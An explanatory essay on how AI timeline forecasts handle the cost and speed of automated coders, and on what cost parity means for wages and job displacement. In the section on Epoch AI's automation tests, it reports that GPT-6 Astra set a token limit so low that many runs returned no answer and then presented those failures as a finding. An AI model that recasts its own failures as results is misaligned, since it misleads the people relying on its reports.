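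The 5% figure probably overstates the difference. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one, and Fable's score covered 113 tasks, while Astra's covered 122. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that OpenAI chose which graphs to publish, and sees no reason for running Fable at maximum. At its maximum setting, a model can reach the point where Ord found that extra spending improves performance very little. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* attributes conflicting cost results from two comparisons of the models to differences in prompts, reasoning effort, stored text and the software running the agent.

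A low price per attempt also doesn't help much if someone has to redo the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards for human employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and again none met the standard for employees.

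When none of an agent's attempts is good enough to use as it stands, whether the agent costs less than a person depends on the cost of repairs. Suppose an employee paid $120 an hour would take eight hours to write a report, at a cost of $960. If an agent drafts it for $10 and the employee spends an hour reviewing it and three hours fixing it, the total is $490. If the fixes take seven hours, the total is $970, which is more than the report would have cost without the agent. A tenfold fall in the price of tokens saves only $9 in either case, but better drafts can save much more. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work.

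## What thresholds do later timeline models use instead?

To add months for cost and speed after a capability date, a forecaster needs a starting price for a system that doesn't exist yet. The AI Futures Project's newer model avoids this by making affordability part of the milestone. Suppose a company builds a system in 2030 that can do all its coding, but can't afford to replace its coders with it until 2032. The old method would give 2030 and then add two years for cost and speed. The new method gives 2032 without a separate adjustment.

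### Two wordings of the Automated Coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project defined the Automated Coder (AC) with a thought experiment. A present-day company removes all its human coders and runs the AI on 5% of its compute. The AI is an AC if coding then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. Because the company is a present-day one, a system shouldn't qualify just because its owner has since bought more chips.

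AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler test that leaves out the 5%. AC arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Under either wording, the AI has to cover all of the coding. If it did 95% of the work a hundred times as fast as people but couldn't do the rest, a company would give up the AI before its engineers, because it couldn't finish its projects without them.

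Later milestones in the model also have compute budgets. A Superhuman AI Researcher must match the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, using 1% of the compute, and must also qualify as an AC. This share is smaller than the AC's because companies now spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must be capable of 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to do any 10% of them at a time and may use half the country's AI compute. The model could therefore count TED-AI as achieved while there were too few chips to do most remote work.

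### From AC to a superhuman coder

The automated coder (AC) is a weaker milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC), which required 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An AC only has to match the combined output of the company's existing coders.

With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for AC and a date of December 2031 for SC. This gap of about a year is the closest current equivalent of the old cost and speed adjustment, but only roughly, because the AC date is the median of many simulations and the SC date comes from a single run with every input at its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that these two statistics sometimes differ significantly. Some of the gap also reflects quality, since an SC has to match the best engineer.

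A year is short for such a large gap. An SC using the same 5% of compute does 900 times as much work as the human engineers. If the cost of a task fell 13-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's 2026 study, a 900-fold fall would take 2.7 years. Lifland's corrected estimates of 9 and 22 months start from almost the same point as an AC, one agent per engineer working at an engineer's speed, but assume much faster improvement than the newer price studies found. Closing the gap in a year would require progress on cost 2.7 times as fast as in Epoch AI's study, which is possible in this model because automated coding speeds up the research that makes AI more efficient.

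### A share of the budget is not a price

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, and 5% of that is $2 billion. If Anthropic had 1,000 engineers, an illustrative number, an AC could cost $2 million a year for each engineer it replaced. An engineer paid $120 an hour for 2,000 hours a year earns $240,000, so the AC could cost more than eight times as much as the engineers.

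An SC on the same budget would do 900 engineer-years of work for each engineer on staff. That comes to about $2,200 per engineer-year, or less than a hundredth of the human wage.

The result depends on the assumed number of engineers. With 5,000, the AC could cost $400,000 per engineer, still well above the wage. The 5% share would equal cost parity only if the company had about 8,300 engineers. With 1,000, the AC would have to do all their work on 0.6% of the company's compute to reach parity.

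These figures are upper limits. The first AC might cost so much less than $2 million per engineer that it would already be cheaper than the people it replaced. But if it cost the full $2 million and costs fell tenfold a year, it would take another 11 months to match the engineer's wage. Forecasters therefore can't assume that cost parity arrives on the same date as AC.

The 2026 wording could be stricter than this if the company considers cost. A company that cares only about getting its code written will keep the AI once the AI alone produces more than the engineers alone. If it also considers cost, the AI's code must be worth at least $1.76 billion a year more than the engineers' code, because the AI costs $2 billion and the engineers cost $240 million. An AI company racing its competitors might well pay that much more, but an ordinary software company probably wouldn't.

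### Where the cost goes inside the model

The AI Futures Model divides coding into many tasks and calculates the labour on each one:

labour on a task = human labour + η × compute assigned to the task

Here η is the amount of human work that a unit of compute can replace. It is zero until AI can do the task, and then it rises as AI improves. If η is 0.01 engineers per chip, replacing one engineer takes 100 chips. If η rises to 1, it takes one chip. Capability and cost therefore appear in the same equation, and the cost of each task starts to fall as soon as AI can do it. The AI 2027 forecast instead treated cost as a separate step near the end.

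The model measures AI's overall capability in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency. The original version found the level that corresponds to AC by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length that the forecasters chose. That length has to allow for the 5% budget, because the model counts all coding as automated once AI reaches the corresponding level. A forecaster who expects the first capable systems to be expensive could require a longer horizon or assume slower growth.

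This makes the allowance for cost harder to see. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, this brings AC forward by about six months, nearly as much as Lifland's whole cost and speed step in 2025. But a reader can't tell how much of the change reflects the quality of the model's work and how much its cost.

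### How the AC forecasts moved in 2026

In the April update, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons, newly tested models and Kokotajlo's lower requirement. AI Futures Project also pointed to the rapid spread of coding agents, citing Claude Code's $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release. It did not give a new estimate of what an AC would cost to run as a reason for the change.

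The two forecasters disagree partly because their intuitions differ. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents points to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer. Lifland also adds time to the model's forecast to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, which in January 2026 put Lifland's median about 18 months after the model's.

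The AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again in August 2026. It clarified that its forecasts now assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

### Coding uplift as the threshold

The August version no longer relies on time horizons alone. The forecasters were unsure which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

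months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC would arrive around May 2028.

The full model gives an uplift of 32 at AC, which would make the wait about 25 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound on the present uplift. Starting from 1.04, the wait would be 44 months. The choice between 20 and 32 therefore affects the wait less than the present uplift does.

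Uplift is so high at AC because AI masters the easier tasks long before the hardest ones, so the engineers can concentrate on whatever remains. Together they can therefore work much more than twice as fast, even though AI alone only matches the engineers alone. If AI did 95% of the coding and never kept anyone waiting, the engineers could spend all their time on the other 5%, and the company would produce 20 times as much code. Without engineers, AI would have to do the hardest 5% as well, and might do it slowly and at great expense.

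Cost also explains why Kokotajlo uses an uplift of 20 instead of the full model's 32. The full model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people. A company could still give AI those tasks, so it could replace its engineers at a somewhat lower uplift.

An uplift of 20 can also be used to estimate the average price of AI work. For every engineer, the AI has to do the work of 19 more. If the company in the earlier example still spent $2 billion on this, it would pay about $105,000 per engineer-year of AI work, less than half the human wage. At an uplift of 32, it would pay about $65,000. An AC could still cost $2 million per engineer replaced, because the average includes a lot of easy work that AI does cheaply, while the AC's price depends much more on the hardest tasks.

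But uplift doesn't measure price directly. An engineer who works twice as fast using $500,000 worth of tokens has the same uplift as one who uses $5,000 worth to work twice as fast. Uplift reflects an AI's speed and quality better than its price, because an engineer gains little from an AI that is slow or whose work needs constant fixing.

The evidence on present uplift is also weak. In surveys at Anthropic, employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the gain (uplift minus 1) rose 12-fold, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months instead, because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to researchers who expect slower growth. The two survey figures are not directly comparable, since the first is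 a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Employees probably also overestimate their own uplift, though a constant bias would affect the starting level more than the growth rate.

### Revenue as the threshold

The August model's other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points:

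revenue = present revenue × 10^(rise in ECI / 15)

They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold a year. But they expect growth to slow soon and use a median of 5- to 7-fold a year at present. If a company reached AC at ten times today's revenue, AC would arrive in one year at the historical tenfold rate and in 14 to 17 months at the slower rates.

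Revenue is evidence that AI is worth its price to some customers, since they can stop paying for agents that cost more than they save. It doesn't show how that price compares with wages. A company could earn $100 billion by replacing $100 billion of human work at the same price, or by replacing $1 trillion of work at a tenth of the price. An AC used inside the company that built it might earn no direct revenue. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

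Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting the uplift inputs.

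### A model in which AI labour is never scarce

The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, uses a model with eight. Kwa objected that the larger model depended too heavily on time horizons. One parameter, controlling whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

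Kwa's model forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do, including the choice of experiments as well as the coding. Let E be effective compute and E₅₀ the level at which AI can do half the tasks. Then the share is

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

where σ is the logistic function and v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the labour on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). When AI can do half the tasks, the factor is 2. At 99% it is 100.

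Going from 50% to 99% requires ln E to rise by 4.6 / v. Kwa puts 1 / v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of between about 1,000 and 240 million. At the model's starting rates, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The increase would then take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Automation would shorten those times, and the slower growth in compute that Kwa assumes from 2029 would lengthen them. The simulations give a median of 2032.

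Kwa's calculation hardly considers cost. It assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so much faster than people, or in so many copies, that the task never holds up the rest of the work. In effect, this assumes that AI labour is already abundant. At 99% automation, AI would have to do the work of 99 extra people for each member of staff. With 1,000 staff and the same $2 billion, each person-year of AI work could cost no more than about $20,000. That is a twelfth of the wage, far below the AC's ceiling but nine times the SC's.

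The METR model is deliberately conservative in other ways. Its automation level approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so the model never produces an AI that can replace every coder, whatever its price. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105% instead, so it does pass 100%. But Kwa's assumption about cost is optimistic, because research would speed up less than the formula implies if the first AI able to do a task were slow or expensive.

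### Running costs as an input

Two older models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, divide AI research into tasks. As the AI Futures Project describes them, they forecast how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. The pace of research then depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers.

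Tracking running costs has an advantage over using a single threshold. Suppose a company has enough compute to run 1,000 AI workers at the efficiency its developers hoped for, but the first capable version needs ten times as much compute per worker, so the company can run only 100. A model with a strict threshold might count this as no automation, while one that tracks running costs can include how much the 100 workers speed up research. Their contribution grows as they become more efficient, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a date when they become cheap enough.

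The disadvantage is that a forecaster still has to estimate how much compute each worker needs. Davidson's model and GATE both estimated the compute needed to train AGI from comparisons with the human brain, and their dates have changed, or differ from each other, for reasons unrelated to the price of labour. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for compute and algorithms. GATE gives 2034. The AI Futures Model also treats the compute for running AI as an input, and adds AC as an intermediate milestone.

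Davidson and Houlden made the opposite choice at Forethought, a research organisation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. These are the multiples SC requires, applied to all AI research instead of coding alone. The definition suits their question of how quickly AI would improve after that point. To turn the result into a calendar date, one would have to add the time until AI research becomes that cheap and fast.

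The AI Futures Project once had a similar requirement in its definition of a superhuman AI researcher. The AI had to match the best researchers with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The current definition only requires it to match the best researchers.

### Limiting what an AI may spend in a test

Forecasters can also account for cost earlier, when they measure capability. In Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, an AI counts as reaching the target score on RE-Bench only if it costs no more than a human per task. They took this rule from the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey. Without it, an agent could keep raising its score by making more attempts and submitting the best one. Eight hours of human work costs $960, so an agent that spends $20 per attempt can make 48 attempts within the limit, while one that spends $300 can make only three.

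When they extrapolated past scores, Lifland and Jurkovic also gave the agents up to 16 hours per task, twice as long as the longest human attempts. An agent could therefore stay within a cost limit and still work more slowly than a human.

Kokotajlo interprets time horizons to include both cost and speed. A model has a horizon of a given length if a company is better off using the model for coding tasks much shorter than that and hiring a human for tasks much longer. The comparison includes the price of tokens, the chance of failure and the cost of checking. On Ord's figures, o3 cost about three times as much as an engineer on 1.5-hour tasks, the longest it could manage at a 50% success rate, so its horizon by Kokotajlo's test was probably shorter.

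The drawback is that such a horizon can change even when the AI doesn't. If a provider halves its price, the task length at which hiring a human becomes worthwhile may increase. The horizon also depends on wages, so the same model would have a longer horizon in San Francisco than in a city where engineers earn a quarter as much. METR's horizon leaves out prices and wages, which makes it easier to compare across models.

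If the horizon grows exponentially, it always stays finite, which on Kokotajlo's reading means there is always some longer task for which a company should hire a human. But Kokotajlo expects AI eventually to beat people on tasks of every length, which would require an infinite horizon. This is a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, although a sudden jump late in the trend would also fit. In December 2025, replacing that faster growth with a plain exponential made Kokotajlo's AC date five years later, 2034. An exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

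### Counting the same gap twice

A forecaster who already limits spending when measuring what AI can do has to be careful about adding months for cost later. Suppose the first AI able to do a month-long project costs ten times as much as a person, the milestone requires a thirtieth of the human cost, and costs fall tenfold a year. The full gap is 300-fold and takes 2.5 years to close.

If the test counts only AIs that cost no more than a person, the measured capability date already includes the first year of the 2.5-year wait. The remaining gap is 30-fold, so the right adjustment is 1.5 years. Adding the full 2.5 years based on the original price would count the fall to human cost twice and put the milestone 3.5 years after the first capable system.

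A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake and leave out the first year, by adding only 1.5 years when the test had no spending limit.

As defined, the steps in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast avoid the double count, because the cost and speed step starts at human cost. A forecaster could still double count when estimating the steps, by allowing extra time for the horizon because early systems will be expensive and then lengthening the cost and speed step for the same reason. The total would then be too long.

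The definition of AC already requires the system to fit within 5% of a company's compute, so adding months for that would count the budget twice. A forecast can still add months until an AC costs no more than an engineer, because the definition doesn't require that. The cost of an AC at the $2 million ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 8.3, while a system that already costs less than an engineer when it qualifies would need no adjustment.

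The table sets out what each threshold requires:

| Threshold | Quality | Speed | Copies | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research | 30 times the best engineer | 30 per engineer | 5% of the company's compute |
| Automated Coder, December 2025 | All the company's coding | Team's output matches that of human coders without AI | No fixed number | 5% of the company's compute |
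| Automated Coder, 2026 wording | Company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | No separate requirement | No fixed number | None stated |
| Uplift anchor | Engineers with AI are 20 times as productive (Kokotajlo), or 32 times (full model) | Included in uplift | No fixed number | None stated |
| Revenue anchor | Good enough for customers to pay for | No separate requirement | No fixed number | What customers will spend |
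| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research and development | Assumed never to hold up research | Assumed sufficient | None |
| Forethought's starting point | All the work of AI researchers | 30 times human speed | 30 per researcher | No limit on price per task |
| Full Takeoff Model and GATE | From 20% to 100% of research tasks | Part of the AI labour that compute provides | As many as the compute can run | Compute for AI workers is an input |
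| RE-Bench rule | A score of 1.5 | Up to 16 hours per task in the extrapolation | No requirement | No more than a human per task |
| Kokotajlo's reading of the time horizon | Better than hiring a human for shorter tasks | Part of the comparison | No requirement | Part of the comparison |

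## Why does cost parity matter for the displacement of human labour?

The Automated Coder milestone describes what AI could do inside one leading AI company. Whether people lose work depends on the decisions of many employers, most of whom will compare the cost of AI with the cost of a person. Cost parity matters because it is roughly where that comparison starts to favour AI. But the price of running an AI is only part of what an employer pays to use it, and some employers have reasons to switch well before parity or well after it.

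### The switching rule

An employer gains by giving a task to AI when an acceptable result costs less that way than it would from a person, allowing for the value of having it sooner. The expected cost of a success, (a + c) / p, already covers the attempt (a), a check of the result (c) and the chance that the attempt is good enough (p). With the remaining costs added, the rule for using AI is

(a + c) / p + i < w + v × hours saved

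Here i is the cost of fitting the result into the company's other work, w is the cost of having a person do the task (including any review their work needs), and v is the value of having the result an hour sooner.

Suppose a programming task takes an engineer two hours, which costs $240 at $120 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $15, but only one attempt in four succeeds. An engineer needs half an hour ($60) to check each attempt and 15 minutes ($30) to merge the one that works. Using the agent therefore costs ($15 + $60) / 0.25 + $30 = $330 on average, so it is cheaper for the engineer to do the task, even though an attempt costs a sixteenth as much as the engineer's work. Checking and merging alone take an average of two and a quarter hours, longer than the task would take the engineer. Raising the success rate from 25% to 36% would make the agent cheaper than the engineer even if token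 prices stayed the same.

Speed can also justify an AI that costs more than a person. An online shop might lose $2,000 an hour while its payment system is down. An engineer could fix it in four hours for $480 in wages, while many AI agents working at once could deliver a checked fix in one hour for $900. The agents would cost $420 more but save three hours, worth $6,000 to the shop. They would be worth the extra money whenever each hour saved was worth more than $140, so the engineer would still be the better choice for a fault that nobody is waiting on.

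Some costs come only once. If a company spends $50,000 connecting agents to its systems and then saves $100 on each task, it recovers the money after 500 tasks. At the same token price, a bank with 5,000 such tasks a year would do so in about five weeks, while a small firm with 50 a year would need ten years.

Cost limited where an earlier form of AI, computer vision, was worth using. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems with the wages that American businesses paid for visual tasks such as inspection. Automation would have been worthwhile for only 23% of those wages. In a bakery with five bakers, for example, checking ingredients by eye took up about $14,000 of wages a year, far too little to pay for a custom system. The 23% is a poor guide to 2026, because a general-purpose agent needs less building for each task.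 The study also calculated what would be profitable and did not observe what employers did. Still, it shows that AI can be capable of a task for years before most employers have a reason to use it.

### Employers who switch early and employers who switch late

An AI company may give a task to AI before the AI costs as little as an engineer, because an engineer's output is worth more to the company than the wage. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists revenue of roughly $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. One more engineer would add much less than these averages, since most of the revenue also depends on chips and existing models. But that amount could still easily exceed an engineer's pay if suitable people are hard to find.

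Suppose an AI company pays an engineer $120 an hour, but each hour of the engineer's time is worth $500 to the company. A two-hour task then takes $1,000 worth of the engineer's time. If an AI can do the task reliably for $400 and an engineer spends 15 minutes checking the result, the total is $525, so the company should use the AI. At an ordinary firm, where an engineer's time is worth roughly the $120 an hour it costs, the AI and the check would cost $430 and the engineer would cost $240, so the firm should give the task to the engineer.

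The AI company has switched early without replacing anyone. The engineer moves to other work worth $500 an hour, so the company wants both the engineer and the AI. It has a reason to cut staff only when an extra hour of engineering is worth less to it than the wage. Checking the AI's work also costs more when engineers' time is worth more, so an AI company, like an ordinary firm, should turn down the agent that succeeds one time in four.

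Companies' spending on tokens is consistent with AI working alongside people. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, nearly a third of what an engineer at $120 an hour earns in eight hours. Actual spending can be far lower. At a mid-sized business software company that set no limit on token use, developers spent an average of $856 each on Claude Code in April 2026, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). That is about 4% of the $20,000 that an engineer at $120 an hour would cost for the month.

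Ordinary firms may also switch late because AI may help less with the software they already have. At that company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, a firm that relies on old code could pay the same price for tokens as an AI company and get much less from them.

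### Who keeps their work when chips are scarce

So far the price of AI work has been a given. If chips are scarce, the price depends on what else those chips could do. Take an invented economy in which an hour of one chip's time can replace two hours of engineering at $120 an hour, three hours of bookkeeping at $40, or an hour and a half of customer support at $20. The chip-hour is therefore worth $240 in engineering, $120 in bookkeeping and $30 in support. Companies will bid for chips until the price matches the least valuable use that still gets any:

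| Enough chips for | Price of a chip-hour | Engineer's hourly pay | Bookkeeper's hourly pay | Support worker's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the engineering | $240 | $120 | $40 | $20 |
| All the engineering and part of the bookkeeping | $120 | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| All the engineering and bookkeeping, and part of the support | $30 | $15 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose AI can do engineering, bookkeeping and support work from the start. While chips are scarce, bookkeepers and support workers keep their jobs because engineering companies outbid their employers for the chips. Economists call this comparative advantage: people keep the tasks in which AI's advantage is smallest, even if AI is better at everything.

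As chips become plentiful, a person competing with AI can charge no more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. Half a chip-hour replaces an hour of engineering, so at $30 a chip-hour the engineer can earn at most $15 an hour. The support worker earns the most because an hour of support takes the most compute to replicate. In practice, engineers would move into support and push pay down there too.

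This also means that different jobs reach cost parity at different times. In the example, a chip-hour at $200 is cheap enough to replace engineers but far too expensive to replace support workers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about three times as fast as supply, which suggests that this kind of bidding could matter soon, at least for the most capable models.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

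Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, follows this reasoning to its long-run conclusion. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) For each kind of work,

work done = human labour + compute / α

where α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. It is the inverse of the η in the AI Futures Model, and it is infinite for work that AI can't do at all. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that compute keeps growing without limit.

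He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without its price rising out of control. His main result is that AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work, while people may continue to do some supplementary work entirely without AI.

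Comparative advantage doesn't protect people in bottleneck work for long. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Energy output could grow with the supply of chips, but deliveries could grow only with the number of people. More energy would soon be of little use without more deliveries, so some of the chips would move to deliveries. Human drivers could still work alongside the AI, at a wage of

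wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replicate the worker's hardest task

In the long run, a unit of compute is worth a constant amount of goods, so wages stay above zero but stop growing. Supplementary work pays even less, since companies would automate it if wages exceeded the cost of the compute needed to replace it. Output grows with compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

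Restrepo also describes two ways automation could proceed. If compute is the constraint, AI can do a task before it is worth using chips on it, and companies don't automate the task until compute is more plentiful. This corresponds closely to a forecast with a cost and speed adjustment. If algorithms are the constraint, compute is already plentiful and companies automate each task as soon as AI can do it, which corresponds closely to a forecast without the adjustment.

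Suppose replacing an hour of an engineer's hardest task takes 20 chip-hours, and the engineer earns $120 an hour. If chip-hours start at $30 and slowly get cheaper, the AI costs the same as the engineer when they reach $6, and the engineer's pay then declines gradually with their price. If chip-hours already cost $3 when developers learn to automate the task, the engineer's pay has to drop from $120 to $60 at once. A forecaster who adds two years for cost is therefore also predicting that employers and workers will have two years' warning. Without that adjustment, pay could fall as soon as AI can do the task.

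*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that compute can do everything. It argues that physical work could keep labour's share of income above zero even with unlimited growth in compute, because physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning (*Moravec's paradox*). Physical work can't preserve a labour share in Restrepo's model just by taking a lot of compute to automate, because unlimited growth in compute eventually meets any fixed requirement. The objection holds only if there is a limit that more chips can't remove, such as a lasting shortage of robots or materials. Restrepo assumes that no such shortage lasts, since he counts energy as part of compute and allows AI to control machines.

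He answers the "human touch" argument similarly. People might prefer a human therapist to an equally skilled AI, but he doubts they would refuse a far better AI that was always available. In his model, the preference for people simply raises α.

### Wages that rise before they fall

Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, allow for a collapse in wages. They rank tasks by the computing needed to do them and assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. Machines can eventually do everything if human work has a maximum complexity, but full automation never arrives if there are always more complex tasks.

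With a fixed supply of labour and capital, wages in their model rise at first and fall later. A much simpler economy shows why. Suppose that output is the geometric mean of many equally important tasks, that a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do, and that there are M machines per worker. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, then

wage = (M × (1 − f) / f)^f

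With ten machines per worker, measured against the wage without machines, this gives:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

At first, machines take over some tasks and make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks. (Above about 91% the formula no longer applies, because people start doing the machines' tasks as well and the wage stays at 1.)

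*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes the effect of automation on wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In a simple model economy, going from 50% to 75% automation lowers the wage from 3.2 to 2.5 if the number of machines stays the same, but raises it to 7.0 if the number of machines quadruples in the meantime. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, full automation takes up to 20 years, and wages grow for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages can also fall without full automation if machines take over tasks too quickly.

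The table also helps explain why Restrepo's conclusion sounds more favourable. He compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no compute, which is like comparing the last row with the first. Workers today have machines that make them more productive, so they have more to lose. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if people and AI compete for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. His result also concerns total wages, which can rise even while some workers lose heavily, and most of the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

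Neither model can predict a date. Korinek and Suh assume a pace of automation rather than deriving it, and their outcomes depend on how much complex work people do. The models are more useful for showing that cost parity on a few tasks can raise wages, while parity on nearly all of them can lower wages sharply.

### How many agents the chips could run

How long a shortage of compute protects people from being replaced depends on how much compute an AI worker needs. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. If an AI worker needed as much compute as a brain, those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people.

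Estimates based on how AI agents run are much higher. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. It based the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), tests of how well the chips serve models, and the cost of an hour of agent work. Memory limits how many agents can run at once because a chip has to hold the model and each agent's history while the agent works.

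The figure counts agents running at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 30 million software engineers in the world, so this is between one and six agents for each of them. An agent that ran all 168 hours of the week would work as many hours as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so the estimate is equivalent to the working hours of about 140 to 720 million people. Agents that also work faster than people would do more in each hour.

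But agents don't do useful work in every hour they run. An agent that fails a task three times takes up as much memory as one that succeeds three times. Companies also need chips for training and for other kinds of AI use, so the real number of agents would be smaller. Epoch AI made a similar point about an earlier estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Its figure of 7 million digital workers did not mean that 7 million people would lose their jobs, because AI systems couldn't do everything people do, however much compute they used.

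The limited supply of agents also constrains the whole economy much more than it constrains a single company. A superhuman coder requires 30 agents per engineer. Giving 30 to every software engineer in the world would take 900 million, more than five times the upper estimate, while a leading AI company with a few thousand engineers would need only a tiny part of the total. Scarcity protects work much less when it doesn't need a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

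### More code and the same number of reviewers

Employers' records show what happens after AI makes one part of a job cheap. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told staff to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other people normally check before it is added.

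He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, output rose less, to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and most of the gain came with accumulated use.

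At $20,000 a month for an engineer, a pull request cost about $940 in pay before the order. By April 2026 it cost about $470, of which only $19 was for tokens and the rest was pay.

Review became the new constraint. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month.

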